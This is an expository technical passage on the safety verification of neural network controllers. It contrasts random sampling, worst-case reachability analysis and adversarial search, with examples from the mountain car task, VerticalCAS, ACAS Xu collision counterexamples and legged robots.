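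Dependence between disturbances also determines how fast the standard deviation grows with time. The reachable set after t steps is ±t in every case, because worst-case radii always add. If the disturbances are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation is √(t/3) and the 99.9% interval covers roughly 1.9/√t of the reachable set. After 2,000 steps, which is 200 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, the interval is about ±85 and the reachable set is ±2,000. If one draw is held for every step, the standard deviation is t/√3 and the interval always covers 99.9% of the reachable set.

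Even partial dependence between steps widens the spread of x(20). If each step keeps the previous disturbance with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a new uniform value, the standard deviation rises from 2.6 to 8.6. The first disturbance lasts the whole run with probability 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135, and it is at least 0.9 with probability 0.05. When both happen, x(20) is at least 18, which means that on average at least one run in 150 ends that high.

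Independence between steps is thus an assumption, and it is false for many disturbances. A gust, for example, lasts for some time. *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads* (eCFR), the US federal design rule for large aircraft, requires engineers to consider both a single gust and random turbulence. The single gust has a prescribed shape, and engineers must try enough gust lengths to find the critical response for each load. The random turbulence has a scale of 2,500 feet. An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds, or fifty steps of a controller that acts ten times a second.

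Sensor errors persist too. Zanetti and Bishop (2017), in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases*, note that white noise plus a strongly correlated part, such as a constant bias, often describes these errors better than white noise alone. Over 2,000 steps, a bias of 0.1 moves the sum by 200, while independent errors drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 give it a standard deviation of 26. The basic filter in NASA's *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) assumes that measurement noise is uncorrelated in time, so Carpenter and D'Souza recommend estimating the biases as extra states whose errors fade gradually. This requires a value for how long the errors last. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, warn that uncertainty about this time can make the estimated errors misleading.

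Neural networks that interpret camera images can also make lasting errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps to guide aircraft along taxiways. It estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light and 53.87% of those taken in the dark. The light usually stays the same throughout a run. Suppose that half of all runs take place in the dark and half in bright light, and that errors are independent once the light is fixed. The probability of ten errors in a row is then 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Pooling the images gives an error rate of about 27%, and treating errors as independent at that rate gives a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 90 times lower. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate probabilistic model for each lighting condition.

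An opponent who wants to push the state as far as possible chooses +1 every time, which produces the strongest correlation. A frequency table of past disturbances does not describe such an opponent, who can change strategy after the analyst has fixed a distribution.

### Feedback shortens the memory of the loop

So far nothing has pushed the state back. Let a controller apply u = −(1 − a)x, with a between 0 and 1, so that

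x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) = a x(t) + w(t).

A learned controller behaves roughly like this near its operating point, where its output is almost proportional to the state. A smaller a means a stronger correction. After many steps the state is

x = w(t−1) + a w(t−2) + a² w(t−3) + …

The worst case again has all disturbances at +1, which gives a radius of 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a). With independent uniform draws, the variances add with squared weights, and the total is (1 + a² + a⁴ + …)/3 = 1/(3(1 − a²)). Dividing the radius by the standard deviation gives

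√(3(1 − a²)) / (1 − a) = √(3(1 + a)/(1 − a)).

| a | Worst-case radius | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.32 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.09 | 24.4 |

For a plain sum of n disturbances, the ratio is √(3n), so (1 + a)/(1 − a) acts as the effective number of disturbances, which is 3 at a = 0.5 and 19 at a = 0.9. A strongly stabilizing controller removes most of each disturbance before the next ones arrive, so the state can come near the worst case when only a few recent disturbances happen to push hard in the same direction. At a = 0.5, a band of 3.29 standard deviations extends to ±2.19 and contains the entire reachable set.

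A set fitted tightly around sampled states can still miss the edge of the reachable set. At a = 0.5, the reachable set extends to 2, but only about one in 14,500 runs with independent uniform disturbances ends above 1.75. The formula also fails outside the controller's linear range, and some tasks depend on large swings. In the mountain car task, for example, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley.

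### No single distribution suits every loop

The held draw nearly fills the reachable set of the plain sum, but it can greatly underestimate the set for other dynamics. If a badly tuned controller overcorrects, so that a = −1 and x(t+1) = −x(t) + w(t), the final state is w(19) − w(18) + … − w(0). Its reachable set is still [−20, 20], but the worst sequence alternates between +1 and −1. With a held draw, the terms cancel in pairs and every run ends at exactly zero. Independent draws give the same intervals as before, ±8.3 and ±14.

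Whether a state near 20 is a real danger here depends on whether the disturbance can change sign at every step. A worst-case analysis over all sequences in the box assumes that it can. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make this assumption when verifying a braking controller that works from camera images. They let conditions such as lighting take any value in their range at every step, although the simulated drives used to train their image model kept conditions fixed within each drive. An analyst who knows that the light changes slowly can constrain the sequences accordingly without assigning probabilities. In their experiments, uniform sampling of initial states and conditions also exposed most of the failing runs, so failures can be easier to find by sampling than the edge of the twenty-step sum.

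No sampling distribution removes this difficulty in general. There are 2²⁰ sums in which each disturbance enters with either a plus or a minus sign, and each has the reachable set [−20, 20]. A sequence of +1s and −1s brings exactly 21 of these sums to 18 or above, namely the one whose signs all match the sequence and the twenty with a single mismatch. Sequences with smaller values never bring more than 21 sums that high. Under any sampling distribution, the probability of reaching 18 or above, averaged over all the sums, is therefore at most 21/2²⁰, and at least one sum has a probability no higher than that. Choosing each disturbance as +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin toss gives exactly this probability for every sum, so no distribution within the bounds can guarantee a higher probability across all of them.

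*Limitations of Realistic Monte-Carlo Techniques* (Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, 2016) proves more generally that for any distribution that respects the bounds, even one with dependent inputs, the guaranteed probability of coming close to the extreme falls exponentially with the number of inputs.

Random sampling can estimate the worst-case radius in relatively few runs if the draws can fall outside the bounds. Kreinovich and colleagues draw each input from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy. Its width is the sum of the individual widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and worst-case radii add by the same rule. About 200 runs determine the width to within 20% with 95% certainty, regardless of the number of inputs. For the twenty-step sum, half of the draws lie outside [−1,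 1], so the system could not produce the simulated runs. The method also requires the output to depend almost linearly on the inputs, and disturbances far beyond the bound can push a learned controller out of the range where this holds.

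## Neural network controllers under random and opposing disturbances

The worst sequence for the twenty-step sum can be written down in advance, but with a neural network in the loop, the most harmful push depends on where the system is and what the network does there. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compared random and opposing pushes on the mountain car, a classic control problem, in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. The car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive it straight up the hill on the right, so it has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough.

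The state consists of the position p, between −1.2 and 0.6, and the velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step,

p ← p + v,

v ← v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The controller chooses u, which is −1 for full power to the left, +1 for full power to the right, or 0. The cosine term is gravity, and δ is a disturbance between −w and w. Because δ is added to u, w = 0.5 allows pushes of up to half the engine's full force. The run ends when the car reaches p = 0.6.

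To build the controller, Julian and Kochenderfer first used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for the three actions, assuming that δ takes the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with equal probability. They then trained a network with five hidden layers of 30 ReLU units to reproduce the scores. The network predicts the table's action with 97.8% accuracy.

### The grid and its reachable cells

The sound analysis divides the state space into 341,523 rectangular cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every action the network can choose inside it. Bounds on the two equations give a polygon that contains every possible next state, for any of those actions and any δ in the interval. The algorithm marks every cell the polygon touches, then repeats the procedure from the marked cells for the next step. Julian and Kochenderfer started with every cell marked. Without disturbances, the marked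 region shrank until only the goal was left, which proves that the car reaches it from every initial state.

A cell that overlaps its own polygon stays marked forever, even if the real car always leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore kept splitting such cells. Most of the splits were at low speeds, near the valley floor, and on the slope around p = 0.4, where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

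They also tried to find the network's possible actions by sampling. With 100 random points per cell, 34 million in all, they found 344,126 pairs of a cell and an action the network can choose in it. The sound tool ReluVal found 344,127 pairs and took 73 seconds, compared with 173 for sampling. Another sound tool, Reluplex, took 16 hours and reported three more pairs, which came from points just outside the cell boundaries.

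Most cells allow only one action, so just 2,604 of the pairs are second or third actions. Sampling found all but one of these, but a proof needs all of them. If an action takes up 1% of a cell, 100 random points miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a miss, the algorithm would leave out the states that action leads to, and the computed set would no longer be a sound over-approximation.

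### Three results for the same disturbance bound

Julian and Kochenderfer define δ as uniformly distributed between −w and w, but their reachability analysis uses only the two endpoints. For comparison, they ran 10,000 simulations from random starting states with δ drawn uniformly at each step, and another 10,000 with δ = −sign(u)·w, which always pushes against the engine at full strength. For each batch, they recorded the longest time any car took to reach the goal.

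| Disturbance | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence within ±w | reachability analysis | the car is sure to arrive for w up to 0.25 |
| Always against the engine | 10,000 simulations | every car arrives for w below 0.5 |
| Uniform, new at each step | 10,000 simulations | the level of w makes no difference |

Someone who saw only the random simulations would conclude that disturbances do not matter to this controller. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the result to the uniform distribution's zero mean, which leaves the disturbance without effect "in expectation", but this cannot be the whole explanation because they recorded the maximum arrival time. A disturbance can make the slowest runs much slower without changing the average. The opposing disturbance also averages about zero if the car accelerates left and right equally often, yet it slows the car because it always pushes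 against the car's acceleration.

The car's energy gives a better explanation. In one step, the engine and the disturbance together add roughly 0.0015(u + δ)v to it. While the car accelerates in its direction of travel, the engine's contribution is positive at every step. The opposing disturbance removes a share w of each contribution, so at w = 0.5 the car gains energy half as fast. Random pushes add energy about as often as they remove it. Over 100 steps at similar speeds with w = 0.5, their net effect has a standard deviation of 0.5/√300, or 2.9%, of the energy the engine supplies. Among 10,000 runs, the one with the least favourable pushes would be about four standard deviations below the mean and lose about 12% of that energy. It would also need an unfavourable starting state to take the longest of all the runs. Independence between steps therefore limits even the longest time, which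 a zero mean alone would not do.

The sound analysis and the opposing simulations bound the true tolerance, the largest w at which the car arrives under every disturbance sequence. The tolerance is at least 0.25, because the analysis proves arrival up to that level, and it cannot be much above 0.5, because the controller fails there under the opposing rule. However, Julian and Kochenderfer chose this rule by hand, and it does not look ahead. A sequence planned ahead might help the car at first to bring it into a state where the network chooses a bad action. The car's arrivals below 0.5 under the opposing rule therefore do not show that it would arrive under every sequence at those levels.

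The tolerance is specific to this network. Under the opposing rule, u + δ equals (1 − w)u, so the car behaves as if it had a weaker engine. Even at half power, a car that always accelerated in its direction of travel would gain energy on each swing and get out of the valley.

Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.5 to over-approximation. The slope at p = 0.4 is a likely source. Gravity there reduces the velocity by 0.0009 per step, and an engine opposed at w = 0.25 adds 0.0011. A car at rest gains only about 0.0002 per step, so any cell that spans a wider range of velocities around zero can overlap its own polygon. The analysis then cannot rule out that the car stays on the slope forever. Smaller cells could raise the lower limit but would require more computation.

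### A pilot who follows old advice

The same paper applies the method to VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, a new generation of such systems. VerticalCAS considers one other aircraft, the intruder, which flies level. Once a second it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. The previous advisory determines which of nine small networks chooses the next one, based on the difference in altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. If they are then within 100 feet of each other vertically, the encounter counts as a near midair collision.

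In this system, the pilot's response is uncertain. After an ordinary instruction to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Using 3.65 million cells and 175 hours of processor time for the networks, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that no near midair collision can happen within these limits. When they allowed accelerations of up to g/2, the reachable set overlapped the danger zone, so they could no longer guarantee this.

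The proof also assumed that the pilot reacts at once. Julian and Kochenderfer next let the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, and again the reachable set overlapped the danger zone. An overlap alone could be an artefact of over-approximation, but they describe a sequence that leads to a near midair collision:

1. The aircraft is slightly below the intruder, and VerticalCAS advises a descent.
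2. The pilot has not reacted yet and climbs for another three seconds, which takes the aircraft above the intruder.
3. VerticalCAS reverses its advice, because climbing further now gains separation.
4. The pilot begins to follow the old advice and descends towards the intruder's altitude.

The cycle then repeats. Three seconds are enough for this, since an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains 100 feet in that time. Each advisory is reasonable for the state in which VerticalCAS issues it, and no single delay is unusual. The harm comes from the timing of the delays, because the pilot's late response counteracts the latest advisory each time.

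To repair VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer added a penalty that stops it from reversing the direction of its advice more than once. After one reversal to a climb, the old instructions to descend expire within three seconds, and the pilot then has only climb advisories to follow. They tracked the number of reversals with each cell in the analysis, and the reachable set no longer touched the danger zone. The repaired system is therefore safe for every pattern of delays up to three seconds, within the acceleration limits.

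The follow-up *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the probabilities behind a later version of the score table. The middle of each acceleration range has a probability of 0.5 and each end has 0.25, with a new draw every second and no delay. These probabilities influence which advisories the system selects, but the safety proof uses only the ranges.

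### Disturbances that react to the state

The opposing push and the late pilot both depend on what the system is doing, whereas wind does not respond to the controller. In a deterministic model, however, a rule that reacts to the state produces one particular sequence of pushes from a given initial state. Replaying that sequence from the same initial state, without looking at the state again, makes the controller fail in the same way. Reacting rules therefore lead to no state outside the reachable set. They are useful because one rule supplies a suitable sequence for each initial state. If the controller or its sensors are themselves random, a reacting disturbance can do more harm than any fixed sequence, because it can adapt to the noise.

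Such a sequence may be unlikely to occur in practice. Adaptive stress testing accounts for likelihood by searching for the most probable disturbance sequence that causes a failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent chooses the disturbance at each step and receives a larger reward for more probable failures. Lee and colleagues first used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

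### Searching for failures of larger controllers

The opposing rule is easy to guess for a car with one engine, but for a robot with a dozen or more joints, nobody knows beforehand which push does the most harm. Researchers therefore use a search to find it.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for initial conditions that cause failures. They tested five agents on each of two simulated tasks, keeping a humanoid standing and driving a car without hitting walls. Failures of a finished agent are too rare to learn from, so they trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The search draws many initial conditions from the usual distribution, runs only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until a run fails. Random testing of the median humanoid needs more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing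 at least one failure, which is more runs than were used to train it. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so it could not rank those 36.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched over disturbance sequences. Their first target was a learned controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking on flat ground in simulation. They trained a second network, called an adversary, to make it fall. At every control step the adversary receives the same observations as the controller and chooses a horizontal push of at most 100 newtons in each direction. For comparison, they tried four standard tests within the same force limit:

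- a constant push of random strength
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a random push lasting 0.2 seconds.

The random pushes never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made it fall every time. By the holdout calculation, 1,000 random runs without a fall support a violation probability of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound may well hold for the distribution of pushes in the test, but the robot can still be certain to fall when pushes of the same size come in a different order.

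In a follow-up study, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their attacker disturbs sensor readings and motor commands, and is penalized for each step at which it does so. It learned not to disturb the robot on flat ground, and to disturb it a few times as it started to climb stairs. Random and learned disturbances had the same bounds.

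| Controller | What the search chooses | Failures under random draws | Failures under search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing humanoid (Uesato and colleagues) | initial pose | 1 in 110,000 runs | 1 in 33 runs |
| Driving agent (Uesato and colleagues) | shape of the track | 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 5 runs |
| ANYmal on flat ground (Shi and colleagues) | push at each step | none in 1,000 runs | every run |
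| G1 trained with random disturbances (Zhang and colleagues) | sensor and motor errors at chosen steps | 5.6% | 100% |
| G1 trained against the attacker (Zhang and colleagues) | sensor and motor errors at chosen steps | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The first two rows give the median over the five agents. In the last two, the controllers have similar failure rates in the random tests, 5.6% and 2.6%. Under the attacker, one controller always fails and the other rarely does. The difference also showed on real ground, where nobody chose the disturbances to do harm. In 20 attempts per terrain, the controller trained with random disturbances completed 45% of climbs on stairs and 55% on slopes, compared with 85% and 90% for the one trained against the attacker. This suggests that the attacker found weaknesses that matter in ordinary use.

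Shi and colleagues addressed realism more directly by penalising abrupt changes in the adversary's output, because an unrestricted adversary tends to jump back and forth between its extreme values. They then attacked a stronger ANYmal controller, which had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary destabilised both the simulated robot and the real one by sending misleading speed commands and falsifying the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees. The robot's normal tilt errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, but nobody has shown that such errors occur in the order the adversary used.

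Random testing becomes less informative as controllers improve, because failures become rare. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked with a learned controller for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about one of 2,800 uniformly sampled runs. They trained a model to score the risk of each candidate piece of terrain and collected most of their new training data where the score was high. Across locomotion and manipulation tasks, the resulting systems failed 59% to 67% less often than the originals. The risk scores rank candidates but do not estimate failure probabilities.

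### When a search finds nothing

One failing run refutes a worst-case claim, but a search that finds no failures can only raise confidence in the claim, because it may have missed the cases that fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that proving the absence of failures by testing alone may take an infinite number of samples.

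Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the walking controller's own reward, a common choice in this field. Training converged, but the robot did not fall. Most of the controller's reward depends on following the commanded speed, so the adversary had learned to make the robot walk badly. A second adversary, with the same force limits but rewarded for causing falls, did make the robot fall. The first test alone would have made the controller seem robust.

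Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push the simulated robot over with a joystick, and 97 failed. The three who succeeded took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an adversary limited to five pushes per second and without access to the joint readings took 1.4 seconds.

A search can also miss failures because it covers too narrow a range of disturbances. Adversaries that could alter only the commands, only the tilt estimate or only the forces on the feet failed against the stronger ANYmal controller, but those that could alter any two or all three succeeded. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of a learned steering model, a search over constant disturbance strengths left one case with low sun unresolved. In that case, a strength that varied along the road drove the model's steering out of its permitted corridor.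 The published quadrotor guarantee has the same gap, since it covers only thrusts that stay constant.

Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler search that reran the initial conditions from failures during training. It often found failures much faster than random testing did, but it found none for one of the humanoid agents, which still had them. That agent had learned to handle those particular initial conditions without becoming safe in general.

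A controller retrained against one adversary can still be vulnerable to another. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues allowed pushes to only one side, retrained the controller against the adversary they found, and then allowed pushes to both sides. A new adversary made the robot fall again, mainly with pushes that the first had not been allowed to use. The retrained version of the stronger controller withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of covering all weaknesses. Each of their training runs tends to settle on one way of making the robot fail. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of methods that look for individual failures.

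Unlike a random test without failures, a search that finds no failures gives no value of ε. The search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent and the holdout bound does not apply. This is true however many runs the search makes, and even if they are much harder than random ones.

Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure probability by sampling risky initial conditions more often, according to a known rule, and reducing the weight of each observed failure in proportion. For the humanoid, estimating this probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for plain random testing. The estimate will often be too low if the predictor overlooks a group of dangerous initial conditions. Like any coverage claim, the estimate also holds only for the original distribution of initial conditions.

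## Collisions of the ACAS Xu networks that millions of simulations rarely met

The searches described so far run forward and look for a failure at the end, but an analyst can also start from the failure and work backward. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* for a set of neural networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. They then ran 300 million random simulations of the same networks for comparison.

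ACAS Xu is the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers used dynamic programming to compute a score for each advisory in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version thinned by a factor of 180 needs more than two gigabytes, which is too much for certified avionics.

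Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore divided the table by the previous advisory (five options) and by the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs at a time. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds.

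The networks in Bak and Tran's study belong to an early research prototype, and the ACAS X standards use the table itself. But the 45 networks have become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with 186 problems about single network evaluations. A typical property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The networks could satisfy every such property and still cause a collision, because each property covers only one advisory, not the flight that follows.

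Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Each run begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. The own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder at 0 to 1,200, and the intruder may come from any direction. A collision here means a near midair collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Since no disturbance acts on either aircraft, the initial state determines the whole run.

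### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before each network evaluation, at first with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a grid cell then lead to the same advisory, so they can evaluate the network once at the cell's centre instead of analysing it over the whole cell. The method works for networks of any size or architecture.

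They also divide the collision states into cells. Because only relative positions and headings matter, they can place the intruder at the origin, flying east. With all combinations of position, speeds, heading, last advisory and vertical motion (constant or shrinking altitude difference), this gives 1,267,200 cells. The search treats each one as follows:

1. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. While a turn command stays fixed, the motion is linear, so inverting a matrix gives the earlier states.
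2. Find the grid cells that these earlier states overlap.
3. Run the networks for all five possible previous advisories at the centre of each cell, and keep the cells where a network issues the command assumed in step 1.
4. Repeat from the kept cells until none remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, the search has found a path from an allowed start to a collision.

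If the search finds no such path from any cell, the rounded system is safe. Any collision would have its last state in one of the cells, the state one second earlier among the kept predecessors, and so on back to the start. The search would therefore have reported that path.

This proof covers only the rounded system. Within a cell, the original network may issue a different advisory from the one at the centre. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such methods analyse only a surrogate. Engineers could address this by building the rounding into the real controller, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran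 say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The counterexamples are collisions that occur with the original networks, without rounding. When the search finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay the run from its initial state with the original networks. If the replay is safe, they halve the grid steps in turn and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision of the original one. The main reason is that if a small ball of initial states follows one sequence of advisories into a collision, the collision states it reaches also fill a positive volume, and a fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside that volume.

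The attempt to prove safety over the full operating range failed because the search found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then restricted the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the position and speed steps. With these changes, the proof succeeded after 3.7 million cells and about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and refining the grid led to a collision under the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

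### A turn into the intruder's path

In one counterexample, the own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots). The own aircraft has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. The advisory is clear of conflict for seven seconds. Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 feet away, the networks advise a weak right turn and keep turning the aircraft right until the collision 54 seconds later. The two aircraft are 253.5 feet apart at the last check.

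Based on the published initial state, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight on. The advisories therefore caused this collision.

In another case, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The own aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it is too slow to get away, so the collision can hardly be attributed to the system's choice of turn. Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks for a longer range, or adding an advisory that forbids turning.

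### What 300 million uniform runs found

Bak and Tran drew the speeds and angles uniformly from their full ranges and the initial distance from 60,760 to 63,160 feet. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two settings. In the first, the aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the second, they are at the same altitude only once, at a time drawn from 25 to 160 seconds after the start. A collision then requires the horizontal distance to be below 500 feet at that moment.

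| | Same altitude throughout | Altitudes meet once |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Frequency | 1 in 88,000 runs | 1 in 21 million runs |
| Fastest own aircraft in a sampled collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fast own aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Timing explains most of the difference between the settings. In the second setting, the right moment lasts roughly one second out of 135, which alone would reduce 17 collisions per batch to about 0.13.

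In the first setting, random testing refutes safety well, since practically every batch contains a collision. It is less reliable for showing which conditions are dangerous. The sampled collisions typically involve a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of about 133 and 998 feet per second. (One sentence in the paper reverses these, but the figures are clear.) The backward search also found collisions with the own aircraft flying at 881.6 and 964.1 feet per second. None of the roughly 95 million random runs in each setting with the own aircraft above 500 feet per second ended in a collision, so an engineer relying on them might wrongly conclude that the system is safe at those speeds.

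In the second setting, a single batch would probably contain no collisions, since an average of 0.07 per batch gives a probability of e^(−0.07), or about 0.93, of seeing none. The bound for a test without violations, ln(1/β)/M, then gives 13.8/1,500,000 at β = 10⁻⁶, so the analyst could report a violation probability below 10⁻⁵. That claim is true, as the observed frequency over all 100 batches is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, some 200 times lower than the bound. The system is still unsafe, because certain initial states lead to a collision every time.

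The collision rate depends heavily on which variables are sampled. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran one million simulations for each of eight sampling schemes, fixing some variables and drawing the others uniformly. With the aircraft at the same altitude, the rate was 0.0008% when all the variables were sampled, close to Bak and Tran's result. It was 0.6% when only the two speeds were sampled, from a particular initial position and heading. When all the variables were sampled and the aircraft reached the same altitude later, one million simulations produced no collisions.

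### Why the unsafe regions are thin

If the speeds, the headings and the whole sequence of advisories stay fixed, moving the intruder's initial position by 100 feet moves its final position by 100 feet. The initial positions that end in a collision for this sequence therefore fit inside a circle of radius 500 feet. The ring from which Bak and Tran drew initial positions has more than a thousand times that area. A collision also requires the right speed, because a change of 10 feet per second moves the intruder by 600 feet in a minute.

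Changes of advisory cut these regions into smaller pieces. Each network's scores vary continuously with its inputs, but the advisory is the option with the best score, so it changes abruptly where two options tie for the best score. Two almost identical states on either side of such a boundary can lead to turns in opposite directions.

Switching between networks then prolongs the effect. Each advisory determines which network runs in the next second. Sheikhi and Bak explain that this keeps the advisories from flickering, since each network can favour the advisory already in force. But a small difference in the state at one moment can also cause a different network to run afterwards, even if the states are again nearly the same.

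The controller also switches networks as the time to loss of vertical separation runs down. In the trace of the collision at 964.1 feet per second, the advisory changes only twice, both times at such a switch. The first turn begins when the countdown reaches 70 seconds and becomes a strong turn at another switch seven seconds before the end. If the countdown had started one second higher, the first switch would have come when the aircraft were about 1,550 feet closer. The final distance is 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so the collision is sensitive to small changes.

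The encoding of angles creates another kind of boundary. The networks receive the intruder's direction as a number between −π and π, measured from the own aircraft's nose. An intruder directly behind can be encoded as either −π or π. These inputs describe the same situation but lie at opposite ends of the input range, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the network gives the same output for both.

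In one counterexample, the own aircraft flies at 111 feet per second and the intruder at 390. After 86 seconds of weak left turns, the intruder's direction moves from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, a real change of 1.3 degrees, and the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. One second later the angle is back on the negative side, at −177.4 degrees, but because the previous advisory is now strong right, a different network computes the next one. This network continues the strong right turn until the aircraft are 471 feet apart. If the own aircraft had kept turning weakly to the left, the distance would have stayed near or above 700 feet. Bak and Tran regard the jump in the angle as a strong candidate for the root cause. The trace supports this, though the switch of network made the change last.

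A designer can remove this boundary by describing the intruder's position with two coordinates instead of a distance and an angle. Bak and Tran report that Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, and proved it safe for two fixed speeds of about 200 feet per second. That proof took 227 hours of processor time, while Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute. However, the slower proof covers the networks without rounding and can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

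### Encounter models and the risk score

Bak and Tran chose the uniform distribution to cover the same range as their proof, and it does not describe air traffic. It makes a 68-knot aircraft just as likely to meet a 650-knot intruder as one at its own speed. Most of its runs also pose no danger. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would have to start about 62,000 feet away and head, relative to the own aircraft, for a zone 1,000 feet wide. A circle of that radius is about 390,000 feet around, so only one run in 390 would bring the intruder into the zone.

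The calculation also shows that, at equal altitude, the networks reduce the collision frequency from one in 390 to one in 88,000. The reduction is still more than a hundredfold after allowing for close passes that fall between two checks.

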